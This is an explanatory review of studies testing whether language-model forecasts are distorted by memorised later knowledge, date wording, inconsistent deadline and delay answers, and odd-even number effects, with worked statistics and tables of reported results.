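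This is the first of two tests. The second moves the limit on knowledge forward to the real forecast date, here 15 May 2005, as in an ordinary test of past forecasts. The model may then use what it knows about early 2005, but it has no equivalent knowledge for 2030. If a model passes the first test and fails the second, context bias is the likely reason. If it fails both, the second test cannot separate the two biases.

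To compare the distributions, Eliseev and Seleznev used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) is the share of real-date forecasts at or below x, and F₂(x) is the same share for the false date. If 60 of 100 real-date forecasts are at or below 1% but only 20 of 100 false-date forecasts are, the gap at 1% is 0.40. D is the largest gap at any x. The researchers pooled the 200 forecasts, reassigned them at random to the two dates 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled D was at least as large as the original. With 100 forecasts on each side, a D of about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level for a single date. Chance would produce about four gaps that large among 80 dates, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. This raises the required D to about 0.28.

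They tested three open models from 2025, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in versions that answer without a separate reasoning stage. For each of 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, every model made 100 forecasts under each date for the interest rate, inflation and GDP growth, for a total of 144,000 forecasts per test.

No model passed either test on any of the three series. In the first test, every corrected p-value was 0.008, the smallest that 10,000 shuffles can produce for 80 dates (80 × 0.0001). A model fails under this correction if its forecasts differ on just one of the 80 dates, so failing does not show how common the differences are. To show this, the next table counts the dates with an individual p-value below 0.0005 in the second test, which is low enough to remain significant after the correction.

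| Model | Interest rate | Inflation | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 59 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 53 of 80 |
| Qwen3 | 62 of 80 | 61 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55 of 80 | 52 of 80 | 56 of 80 |

Overall, the forecasts clearly differed in 508 of 720 cases (71%). Some of the matches are uninformative. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 gave the same distribution of interest-rate forecasts under both dates throughout 2009 and from May 2020 to February 2021. The rate was already zero in those periods, so the models may have predicted no change.

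### November 2008 and May 2021

On 15 November 2008, the interest rate was 1.0%, the latest GDP growth figure was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. In the first test, models had to ignore everything after 15 November 2005. Eliseev and Seleznev print one sample answer per model for each date.

| Model | Rate forecast for November 2009, real date | Rate forecast for February 2031, false date |
|---|---|---|
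| Kimi K2 | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The actual rate in November 2009 was 0%, so the real-date answers were off by at most half a percentage point. When the same figures had a 2030 date, the forecasts were 2.5% or more. These are single answers, not averages, but Eliseev and Seleznev report that all three models gave lower forecasts under the real date for all three series.

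Kimi K2's explanation shows that its forecast drew on recalled events, since it cites a 40% fall in share prices and severe problems in credit markets, neither of which was in the prompt. DeepSeek's explanation mentions no outside events. Under the 2008 date, it treats weak growth as more urgent than inflation and predicts that the rate will fall to zero, while under the 2030 date it treats inflation as more urgent and predicts a rise. Both arguments are reasonable, so someone who read only the 2008 argument would have no reason to suspect recall.

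The 2008 case does not prove that the models used information from 2009. Share prices had already fallen by 15 November 2008, and a human forecaster that day would also have expected rate cuts. In the first test, the models did not ignore the preceding three years when told to, so it is doubtful that they would ignore the following year. Direct references to later events would be stronger evidence, but Eliseev and Seleznev found only a few when they read samples of 20 answers for November 2008 and May 2021.

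The second test did produce a clear example. Qwen3 had to forecast inflation for July 2009 as if the date were 15 August 2008, when the latest inflation rate was 5.5%. Its explanation refers to the "sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009". It forecast 2.1% and called deflation unlikely, but prices fell by 2.1% over the year. Knowledge of later events moved the forecast in the right direction but did not make it accurate.

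The answers for May 2021 are a better illustration of context bias. The interest rate was zero, GDP growth was 0.4% and inflation was 4.2%. In the second test, Kimi K2 forecast GDP growth of 6.0% under the real date and 1.2% under the 2030 date. Its real-date explanation cites vaccinations, a large stimulus law from March 2021 and the low base from which growth was measured after the pandemic. All of this was public knowledge in May 2021, but the model would have no such information about an economy in 2030, even if it had the same figures for the same reasons.

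Eliseev and Seleznev tested a simpler explanation for the failures, that the models respond to any change in the date, as they do on benchmarks. They kept the limit on knowledge fixed at August 2025 and moved the forecast date in quarterly steps from August 2025 to November 2035, a range beyond or close to the end of what the models could know. The forecasts varied more than chance would predict, but in most of the cases they examined, the variation was much smaller than the gap between forecasts made with real and false dates.

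Qwen3 was the main exception. Some of its GDP forecasts depended on the month, which could have affected the results because the false date was always in February and most of the real dates were not. Large differences remained when the researchers repeated the test with a false date in the same month as the real one. With the February 2025 figures, however, Qwen3's inflation and GDP forecasts varied about as much between future dates as between the real and false dates, so failing the test on that date is poor evidence of recall.

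### What a model remembers of economic data

To test recall directly, Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, for US economic figures for each quarter since the 1940s. The model had no internet access, and they averaged ten answers per quarter. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points when the model could use all its training data.

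| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model recalled recent unemployment almost exactly but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP and industrial production. Its errors may have fallen over the decades because it remembered recent ones better, but the economy was also more volatile in earlier decades. For most series, the errors roughly doubled in the year before the model's knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Background knowledge probably starts to thin out before the cutoff because people take time to write about recent events.

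The government publishes a first estimate of each quarter's GDP and revises it later, sometimes by a lot. Crane and colleagues asked for each version separately and found that the model mixed them. When they asked for the revised figure, the answers best fitted a weighted average, with 59% on the revised figure and 41% on the first. When they asked for the first figure, the weights were 66% on the first and 34% on the revised. If growth was first reported as 2% and later revised to 4%, these weights give 3.2% for the revised figure and 2.7% for the first. A model asked to forecast as if from a past date would therefore start from a figure that already included part of a later revision.

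The researchers also tested whether growth in the next quarter affected the model's answer for the current one. They told the model not to use data from later quarters, and calculated the difference between the next quarter's growth and the median professional forecast of it. If the model followed the instruction, its error for the current quarter should have been unrelated to this difference.

In a simple comparison, the model's answer for the current quarter was unrelated to the surprise in the next quarter. After the researchers controlled for expected growth and for growth in the current and two previous quarters, a relationship appeared in two shorter periods, but not over the whole period, which included the extreme swings of 2020. From 1960 to 1989, a one-point surprise in the next quarter went with an answer 0.27 points higher for the current one. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020,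 the answer was 0.16 points higher.

Crane and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. Data revisions might also explain the pattern. If a quarter's figure tends to be revised up when the next quarter is unexpectedly strong, a model that mixes in revised figures would show the same pattern without using the next quarter's growth. The model would still be using later information, but the remedy would be different.

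A forecaster also needs to know which data have already been published. For every day in a 60-week period from January 2014, the researchers asked the model for the latest month with published data in each of 13 economic series. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one series named a month whose data had not yet been published. No single series had this error on more than 7% of days. If errors in the 13 series were independent and equally common, a rate of 1.7% in each would produce the overall figure.

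Some of these mistakes were reasonable. The unemployment figure for December 2014 came out unusually late, on 9 January 2015, but the model's output seems to have followed the usual schedule, which would have put the release a week earlier.

### How precisely models date facts

A model can ignore everything after a certain day only if it has learned when each thing happened. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of knowledge in *On the Robustness of Temporal Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They tested 18 models on 600 well-known facts that were true for a limited time, such as who led a country or which team a footballer played for.

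One study put different dates before the same question and measured the probability that the model gave to a fixed answer. For example, "Barack Obama" should be more probable after "In 2012, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 2021. The study paired correct dates with incorrect ones, making an average of 638 comparisons per fact, and wrote the dates as a year, a month and year, or a full date.

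Models with 8 billion parameters or more got about 90% of comparisons right. But Llama 3.1 70B got every comparison right for only about a quarter of the facts, and the best model, Gemma 2 27B, for about 27%. The models made no errors on many more facts when the date was only a year. Adding a month or a day made errors more common, even though the correct answer was the same for "May 2015" as for "2015".

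Requiring a perfect score may make the models look worse than they are. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each comparison right would be perfect on only 53% of facts with 638 comparisons each (0.999⁶³⁸). Some dates are also labelled wrongly. The researchers' examples mark Andrés Iniesta as a Barcelona player on 30 December 2018, but he had left for a Japanese club that summer. The source data gave only the year he left, so that date should not have counted as correct or incorrect. A model that knew about the move could have lost points for it.

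Even so, the results suggest that models usually associate a fact with roughly the right period but not with its exact start and end dates. The probability of the correct answer rose as the date approached the period in which the fact was true, and peaked around the dates when it began or stopped being true. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest this is because writers mention a fact most often when it changes. Uncertainty about exact dates is a problem for forecasting, because the model most needs to distinguish events just before the forecast date from those just after it.

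### Telling the model to ignore later knowledge

Researchers often respond to lookahead bias by telling the model not to use later information. In Sarkar and Vafa's test on company calls, this instruction reduced the share of answers that mentioned "COVID-19" by name from 12.2% to 6.8%. That count doesn't measure how much the model's later knowledge influenced the other answers.

Newer models and stricter wording have not solved the problem. Eliseev and Seleznev's prompts opened with "IMPORTANT!!!" and the three models still failed. Crane and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to forecast one quarter ahead using only information available at the time. Its errors were only modestly larger than without this restriction, and often somewhat smaller than those of professional forecasters. The model may therefore have used memorised outcomes, but the evidence is not conclusive because its recall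 was imperfect even without the restriction.

Changing the instructions to correct one error can introduce another. When asked for the latest published data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often named an older month than it should have, and its answers sometimes described this choice as conservative. Crane and colleagues therefore instructed it to name the newer month whenever it was more than 50% sure. Its answers about construction spending became more accurate. For inflation, the instruction almost eliminated outdated answers, but more answers named data that had not yet been published, and overall accuracy fell.

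These results cover models from 2023 to 2025. A newer model may follow such instructions better, but researchers would need a test like the one with false dates to show this, because a model's explanation of its answer can leave out information it used.

### Hiding the date

Another approach is to remove dates and names from the prompt so that it doesn't point to a particular set of stored facts. Sarkar and Vafa removed all years and month names from 1,000 company calls held between 2003 and 2022 and asked GPT-4 to guess the year of each call. The guesses had a correlation of 0.79 with the true years. Since the calls were spread evenly over 20 years, this implies a typical error of at least 3.5 years. GPT-4 could therefore usually tell a call in 2005 from one in 2020, but could not reliably tell a call in 2019 from one in 2020.

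The model was better at identifying companies. In 100 calls, it named the company 70% of the time after the researchers removed the name, and 61% of the time after they also removed its products. Longer extracts made the company easier to identify. A model that can work out the company or the year when asked may not do so while forecasting, but a researcher who relies on masking has to assume that it doesn't.

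Masking can also remove information that a good forecast needs. Sarkar and Vafa note that "slow and steady" may mean something different for a manufacturer than for a technology company. Even with dates removed, an unusual combination of economic figures, such as a 1.0% interest rate with 3.7% inflation, may identify the period.

A false date is a stronger form of masking because it points the model to a period it has no facts about. With their strict prompt, Eliseev and Seleznev found almost no references to events after the knowledge limit in the answers dated 2030, although such references appeared in early experiments with a milder prompt. They suggest that false-date forecasts might eventually measure accuracy more fairly, but only for models that pass the first test, which no model has done so far.

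### Testing on later events or training on earlier text

The most direct way to prevent recall is to use only events from after the model's training, but this takes time. A quarterly series produces four new values a year, and researchers must wait a year to score a one-year forecast.

A model's stated knowledge cutoff is also an unreliable start date for test questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. The output was that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the output was the correct date, 15 November. The changed date may have drawn out information that the model had learned in training but did not otherwise output. However, news reports in October had discussed a possible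 visit, so the answer could also have been a guess. The model's release date is a safer start date, provided that the system prompt does not contain later news.

A model with no knowledge of later events can sometimes work out the answer to a question from the date of the test. In 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was an open question. A researcher testing models in 2025 could include it only if the answer was already settled. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer had to be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another allowed similar deductions. A chat template that prints the real current date gives the model the date it needs for these deductions.

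Letting the model search old documents can introduce further leaks. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to pages from before 2020, the top results concerned US politics. The date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, so the search engine had probably ranked old pages using later knowledge. Another result was a page from after the cutoff with the wrong date.

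The alternative is to train a model only on text from before the period of interest. Sarkar and Vafa recommend this and point to StoriesLM, a family of models with a separate version for each cutoff year. The training text then contains no reports of later events, so the model doesn't have to be told to ignore them, but the choice of texts can still leak information about later events. For example, if a developer in 2020 collects old news only about companies that still exist, a model trained on the articles up to 2010 will learn mostly about companies that survived. Its predictions may then be too optimistic about small companies, which are more likely to close after a bad year.

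The main practical limitation of models trained only on text from before a cutoff date is their size. Eliseev and Seleznev wrote in March 2026 that, as far as they knew, all such models were several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones, because training a new model for every cutoff is expensive. A small model can show how much of the future was predictable from the text of its time, but not how well a much larger model would have forecast without its memory of the outcome.

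## Deadlines and time horizons that should give ordered answers

A model cannot recall the outcome of a future event, but researchers can check some of its predictions immediately by comparing them with each other. The probability that an event happens by a deadline must not fall as the deadline moves later. Similarly, when a model chooses between money now and money later, a longer wait should not make the same later payment more attractive. In both cases the number in the prompt should change the answer, so the artefact to look for is a change in the wrong direction.

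### A reversed pair of deadlines

The event from the earlier example has a steady 5% chance each month, so it happens within n months with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table compares this probability with model answers invented for illustration.

| Deadline | Probability at 5% a month | Model's answer | Chance the answers imply for the added months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14.3% | 15% | 15% |
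| 4 months | 18.5% | 14% | −1% |
| 6 months | 26.5% | 27% | 13% |

Each of the three answers looks reasonable on its own, but the first two together imply a −1% chance that the event happens in the fourth month, which is impossible. The wrong order alone doesn't show whether the 15% is too high or the 14% is too low.

A bettor could profit from the mistake. Suppose the model trades tickets that each pay $1 if the event happens by its deadline, and uses its own probabilities as prices. The bettor sells the model a three-month ticket for 15 cents, buys a four-month ticket from it for 14 cents, and keeps the 1-cent difference.

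| When the event happens | Bettor pays out | Bettor collects | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first three months | $1 | $1 | 1 cent |
| In the fourth month | nothing | $1 | $1.01 |
| Later or never | nothing | nothing | 1 cent |

The bettor cannot lose. The bettor could repeat the trade without limit at fixed prices, so the profit would not measure how serious the mistake was.

### Measuring the size of a violation

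Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, solve this problem with a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. Moving the price of a statement from p₀ to p₁ earns log(p₁/p₀) if the statement turns out true and log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it turns out false. The violation is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. If the earlier deadline has probability p and the later one has a lower probability q, the bettor does best by moving both to the same price, and the violation works out as:

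V = −2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

The researchers count a pair as a failure when V is at least 0.01.

| Earlier deadline | Later deadline | V | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14% | 0.0002 | no |
| 22% | 14% | 0.011 | yes |
| 60% | 50% | 0.010 | yes |
| 4% | 1% | 0.010 | yes |

The threshold excludes small reversals like the one in the example because a model's forecasts vary a little from run to run. It is stricter near 0% and 100%, where a change of a few percentage points can multiply the odds.

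Their second measure divides the difference between the two forecasts by √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)), plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It treats each forecast as the share of simulated futures in which the event happens. Its threshold of 0.129 corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations with 400 simulations. The 15% and 14% pair scores 0.02, so it passes this test too.

### How often forecasts came out in the wrong order

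Deadlines are one case of a more general rule that if one event implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Paleka and colleagues tested this rule and nine others. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 from a set generated from news articles, all with known answers by late August 2024, plus 900 that GPT-4o wrote about events up to 2028. To make each pair, GPT-4o wrote a consequence of an original question, and another model call checked the logic. In one valid pair, the second question lowers the infection rate that defines an epidemic from 15 to 10 per 100,000 people. The forecasting model saw only one question of a pair at a time.

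The table shows failures by the betting measure. The last column comes from a separate check, in which two wordings of the same question should have received the same probability.

| Model | Questions | Wrong order | Different answers to a rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | forecasting sites | 27% | 56% |
| o1-mini | news articles | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | news articles | 10% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | events up to 2028 | 7% | 37% |

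The researchers ran no separate deadline test, so these figures are not failure rates for deadlines. They mention ordered sequences only as a possible extension and credit the idea to Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, who in 2023 proposed checking forecasts of a quantity at successive dates. For example, the world record for the 100 metres can only get faster, so a forecast for 2030 should not be slower than one for 2028. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr also found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo broke simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

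The last column suggests that noise could explain most of the ordering failures. If an event and its consequence were equally probable, random errors would put them in the wrong order about half the time, so the rate of ordering failures would be half the rate for rewordings. The observed rate is at or below that level in all four rows. The failures could therefore come from imprecision in each separate forecast, even if the models could identify that one event implied the other.

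Paleka and colleagues tried to repair GPT-4o mini's forecasts by combining its answers to a question and its rewordings. After four rounds, each forecast was a weighted average, in log odds, of the answers to five successive wordings. Ordering failures fell from 10% to 2%, although the procedure never compared a question with its consequence. This also suggests that many of the failures were random errors, because averaging reduces those but would not normally correct a misunderstanding that affected all five answers.

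Noise is most likely to reverse the order of a model's estimates when the deadlines are close together. Suppose the estimates for the steady 5% event are correct on average, but each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The model would give four months a lower probability than three months in 22% of single comparisons, but would reverse three and six months in less than 2%. Averaging 20 answers per deadline would reduce the 22% to less than one in a thousand. A reversal that remains after this averaging needs another explanation. The numeral itself might be the cause if odd and even horizons get different answers.

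These models date from 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail. The newer models in this group were not always more consistent. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-mini after GPT-4o mini, but o1-mini failed more often on the news questions.

### Ordered answers can still be wrong

A model that gives an event a 20% chance of happening within three, four or six months satisfies the ordering rule, even though the deadline has no effect on its answers. Paleka and colleagues connect ordering checks with scope insensitivity, the human tendency to give similar estimates for quantities of very different size. A deadline test should therefore also report how much the probability rises as the deadline moves later. If an event has a steady 5% chance of happening each month, the answer for six months should be nearly twice the answer for three.

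Among the models tested, consistency on implications was only loosely related to accuracy. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Across models, the correlation between larger violations and worse Brier scores was 0.51 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.21 on the news questions. Making GPT-4o mini's forecasts agree with its forecasts for the opposite event reduced ordering failures to 3%, but worsened its Brier score from 0.185 to 0.201. Making them agree with its forecasts for rewordings of the same question improved the score to 0.175.

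The wording of a deadline can also make a correct answer look inconsistent. In one of the paper's examples, the question's title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but under the detailed rules a landing counts up to 31 December 2030, a year later. If another question asked about a landing by June 2030, its deadline would be later than the one in the title but earlier than the one in the rules, so the order of the two questions' deadlines would depend on which wording the model followed.

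The time left until a deadline also depends on the starting date, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the models saw one. One appendix describes a prompt with the question's title, rules, resolution date and, where available, creation date. According to another, the forecaster sees only the title and rules.

### Money now or money later

Someone who receives $25 next week can keep it until next month, so the earlier payment is normally worth at least as much as $25 next month. When a model chooses on a user's behalf, the smallest payment it accepts should therefore stay the same or increase as the delay grows.

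Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount after one of four delays. They repeated every question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions. The last column of the table shows the later amount that would be worth the same as $100 now at a constant interest rate of 5% a year, compounded continuously.

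| Delay in the prompt | Amounts offered | Step | Indifference at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | $0.10 | $100.42 |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | $0.50 | $102.53 |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | $1 | $105.13 |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | $1 | $128.40 |

For each model, the researchers found the annual rate between 0% and 20% that best fitted its choices. A model that followed its rate perfectly would always take the $100 when the later payment was below the indifference amount and wait when it was above. The reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between this pattern and the model's choices.

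The best-fitting rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 had the highest reliability, at 0.98, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 0.80. Newer models tended to score higher. In a separate test of 15 models, the prompt stated the interest rate to use, and every model chose correctly at least 94% of the time, even though the amounts were close to the point of indifference. Any irregular choices are therefore unlikely to come from a failure to calculate interest.

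Applying one interest rate to every delay is a stricter requirement than giving larger amounts for longer delays. A model that applied 20% a year to one month and 4% to six months would give $101.68 and $102.02, so the longer delay would still get the larger amount. People often discount short delays at a higher annual rate than long ones, which need not break the ordering rule. Fish and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mazeika and co-authors suggesting that models may do the same.

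High reliability is thus good evidence that most of these models handled widely separated delays sensibly, but much weaker evidence about neighbouring ones. At 5% a year, the indifference amounts for three and four months are $101.26 and $101.68. The 42-cent difference is smaller than the step the researchers used for six months, so testing these delays would need finer steps as well as many repetitions.

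### Longer waits for less money

Results on small open models are less orderly. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families a choice between a smaller amount sooner and a larger amount later. In the first set of questions, the smaller amount came today and the larger one after 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 120 or 180 days. The second set used payments today and after two, four and six weeks.

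They then fitted the probability of waiting to the delay d and the premium r, which is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one:

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)))

Waiting should become less likely as the delay grows and more likely as the premium grows, so b₁ should be negative and b₂ positive. If b₁ is −0.01 per day and b₂ is 0.04 per percentage point, the premium must rise by 0.25 points for each extra day to keep waiting equally likely, or by 7.5 points for 30 days.

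Most of the fitted models lacked this structure. For Qwen3 4B with reasoning turned on, the premium that kept the probability of waiting constant fell as the delay grew. Qwen3 8B was the clearest exception, both with and without reasoning, although it hardly discounted short delays. Reasoning made models more consistent on the study's general tests of rational choice, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but it did not reliably correct how they treated time.

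These slopes are hard to interpret because nearly all of the 84 combinations of amounts and delays in the two sets offer a very high return for waiting. One offers $6 today or $7 in six weeks, a return of 17%. A model with a steady interest rate of 5% a year should wait in at least 83 of the 84 cases. The only possible exception is $54 today against $55 later, if the delay for that pair was 180 days. A patient model's answers would therefore barely vary, and a few random choices could determine the slope. Still, Qwen3 8B produced the expected pattern on the same questions, so they can reveal ordered answers in at least some models.

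A fitted slope also doesn't show which delays a model puts in the wrong order. The formula allows only a steady rise or fall, so a model could reverse 30 and 60 days, order the rest correctly and still have a slope in the right direction. Finding such a reversal would require testing the same two amounts at every delay, but in the first set each smaller amount appeared with only one of the seven delays.

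### Twelve months, four quarters and one year

A model should give the same answer when the same period is described in two ways. Comparing the answers could reveal whether it responds to the length of the period or to the numeral and unit in the prompt. The delays in *EconEvals* cannot separate these effects, because going from "6 months" to "1 year" doubles the period but lowers the numeral. Adding "12 months" with the same amounts would show whether the choice of unit matters.

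Fish and colleagues tested whether their results depended on other wording by giving the user 36 different names. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the implied interest rate, and the name had no significant effect. This makes it less likely that just any small change to the prompt would alter the result. Changing the unit of time could still alter it, because the model has to use the unit to work out the delay, while the name is unrelated to the delay.

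*Sparks of Rationality* mixes units of time in its questions without comparing their effects. According to the description of the second set, the delay is given in days for the sooner payment and in weeks for the later one. A prompt could offer $10 "in 14 days" or $12 "in 4 weeks", for example. In 21 of the 84 combinations, the longer delay has the smaller numeral, so overweighting the numerals could have contributed to the disordered results. Tak and colleagues fitted all the questions together, so their analysis can't show whether it did.

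Any comparison of time units also needs ordinary rewordings as a baseline, because o1-mini gave clearly different probabilities to more than half of the reworded forecasting questions even without a change of unit. A difference between "12 months" and "1 year" is informative only if it is larger than the differences between other equivalent wordings, or always in the same direction. The periods must also be exactly equal. "One month" is not always 30 days, and "four quarters" can mean the next twelve months or the next four complete calendar quarters, which may end almost three months later.

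## Odd and even numbers

A parity effect is a systematic difference between a model's outputs for odd and even numbers that trend, season and roundness do not explain. Such an effect could lead a model to give an earlier deadline a higher probability than a later one. For the event with a steady 5% chance each month, a model that added 5 percentage points to the correct probability whenever the number of months was even would give 23.5% for four months but only 22.6% for five. It would still give three months a lower probability (14.3%) than four, so the error would appear at every second step. Averaging many answers would not remove this error.

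No one appears to have published a controlled test of whether odd and even months, quarters, years or horizons get different answers. The sweep of every date in 2024 tested for a trend over the year and for patterns shared between models and datasets, but both tests could miss an odd-even difference. A difference that alternates from day to day hardly correlates with the time of year, and a shared difference could be too weak to notice. For example, if every model scored above its own average on 57% of odd days and 43% of even days, two models would be on the same side of their averages on 0.57² + 0.43² = 51% of days, no more than the sweep found. Comparing the 187 odd-numbered days of 2024 with the 179 even-numbered ones would be a simple first test.

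Zahran and colleagues found that the month affected the Llama models' output, but the months that stood out for Llama 3.2 3B were January and December, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered. The evidence for a parity effect is therefore indirect and concerns how models represent and choose numbers.

### How models represent odd and even

A model turns each token into a list of values called an embedding. If we put the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, we can describe how each value changes from one number to the next as a sum of waves, known as Fourier components. A wave with period 10 has the same height at 3, 13 and 23. A wave with period 2 separates odd from even numbers:

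w(n) = A × cos(πn) = A × (−1)ⁿ

Its height is A at every even number and −A at every odd one.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many models. To study how a model uses such components to add, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. When the model added 15 and 93, components with long periods raised the scores of all numbers near 108. One layer raised the scores of even numbers, which favoured 108 over 107 and 109, and other layers used periods of 5 and 10 in the same way. The five strongest components together were enough to single out 108.

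The same network, trained on addition from scratch, did not develop these components and was less accurate. With embeddings from a pre-trained model, it made no errors on the test sums. Models therefore seem to learn something about odd and even numbers from ordinary text, before anyone trains them on arithmetic.

Later work found similar patterns outside addition. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like representations of numbers in ordinary sentences, across six models from three families. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in several kinds of language model and in older word embeddings, but only some of these systems cleanly encoded properties such as whether a number is odd.

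A strong component reflects an average over many numbers, so it does not guarantee that the embedding cleanly separates odd numbers from even ones. Suppose odd and even numbers differ by 1 on average in some part of the embedding, but individual numbers vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. With 500 numbers of each kind, the difference in averages would be about eight standard errors, but a classifier using only this part would label about 60% of numbers correctly.

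### Why the feature may not affect other answers

A model that encodes parity perfectly may still not use it outside arithmetic. Training rewards the model for using parity when it adds numbers, since two odd numbers always have an even sum. It gives the model no similar reason to let parity affect whether it recommends different investments for four-year and five-year horizons.

A language model can represent a time horizon internally and still make choices that hardly depend on it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters in the internal state of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The model then chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000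 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options.

The format of a date could also matter. "4 months" contains a numeral, and the last token of a year such as 2026 usually shows whether the year is even. The last digit can affect OLMo 2's choice of tense for future years, but probably because it places the year before or after the present rather than because it is odd or even. "June" contains no number, so the model would first have to connect it with 6. If number embeddings cause a parity effect, the effect should be larger for "2026-06" than for "June 2026".

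### Training a model on odd and even dates

The closest experiment on dates deliberately taught a model an odd-even pattern. *Tell, don't show* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented weather reports for January to October, in which the chance of rain alternated between 20% and 80% from one month to the next. The model learned the rates for those ten months but did not continue the pattern into November and December.

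When the weather alternated between odd and even years instead, the model did extend the pattern to years outside its fine-tuning data. Its predictions became erratic around 2020 unless the fine-tuning data ended earlier. The paper suggests this was because 2020 was close to the end of GPT-3's original training data.

The better result for years may be because models can detect parity more easily in numerals than in month names. But the model could also have memorised ten separate rates for the months, which would not have helped it predict the other two. The experiment shows that a 2020 model could learn to respond to odd and even years when its training data rewarded this, but not that models do so without such training.

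### Odd numbers in arbitrary choices

Two studies from October 2026 examine how models choose between numbers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked open models with up to 8 billion parameters for a random integer between 1 and an upper limit. Ansari calculated the probability of each integer from the model's token probabilities instead of collecting sample answers, and compared base models with their fine-tuned versions.

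A simple count of odd answers would mislead for two reasons. First, many fine-tuned models strongly favour one answer. With a limit of 30, Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of almost 100% when its reply had to begin with "Answer:". That answer is odd, but the model may favour it for reasons unrelated to parity. Second, fine-tuned models avoid round numbers. Leaving out the multiples of 10 between 1 and 100 removes ten even numbers and no odd ones, so a model that chose uniformly from the remaining 90 would pick an odd number 56% of the time.

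Ansari therefore excluded multiples of 5, the two endpoints and each model's most likely number, then divided the average probability of the remaining odd numbers by that of the remaining even ones. A ratio above 1 means that the model gave the odd numbers a higher average probability.

| Upper limit | Median ratio, base models | Base models preferring odd | Median ratio, fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned conditions preferring odd |
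|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.09 | 11 of 16 | 1.64 | 21 of 33 |
| 30 | 1.01 | 9 of 16 | 1.24 | 21 of 33 |
| 100 | 1.16 | 16 of 16 | 2.09 | 27 of 33 |

Only the result for 100 is clear. If each condition were equally likely to favour odd or even numbers, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 6 would have a probability of 0.0003, compared with 0.16 for 21 to 12. But the 33 conditions come from only 17 models, 16 of which gave usable results both with and without "Answer:" at the start of the reply. If each model's two results always agreed, the evidence would be more like 14 models out of 17, for which the probability is about 0.013. The median ratio also falls from 2.09 to 1.20 when the three most probable answers are excluded instead of one.

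Ansari attributes much of the raw preference for odd numbers to models avoiding round numbers and having favourite answers. The printed figures suggest that favourites matter more. With a limit of 100, fine-tuned models almost never chose multiples of 10, which are all even. But they also chose the other multiples of 5, which are all odd, only 16% as often as they would if all numbers were equally likely, so the effects on the balance of odd and even numbers nearly cancel out.

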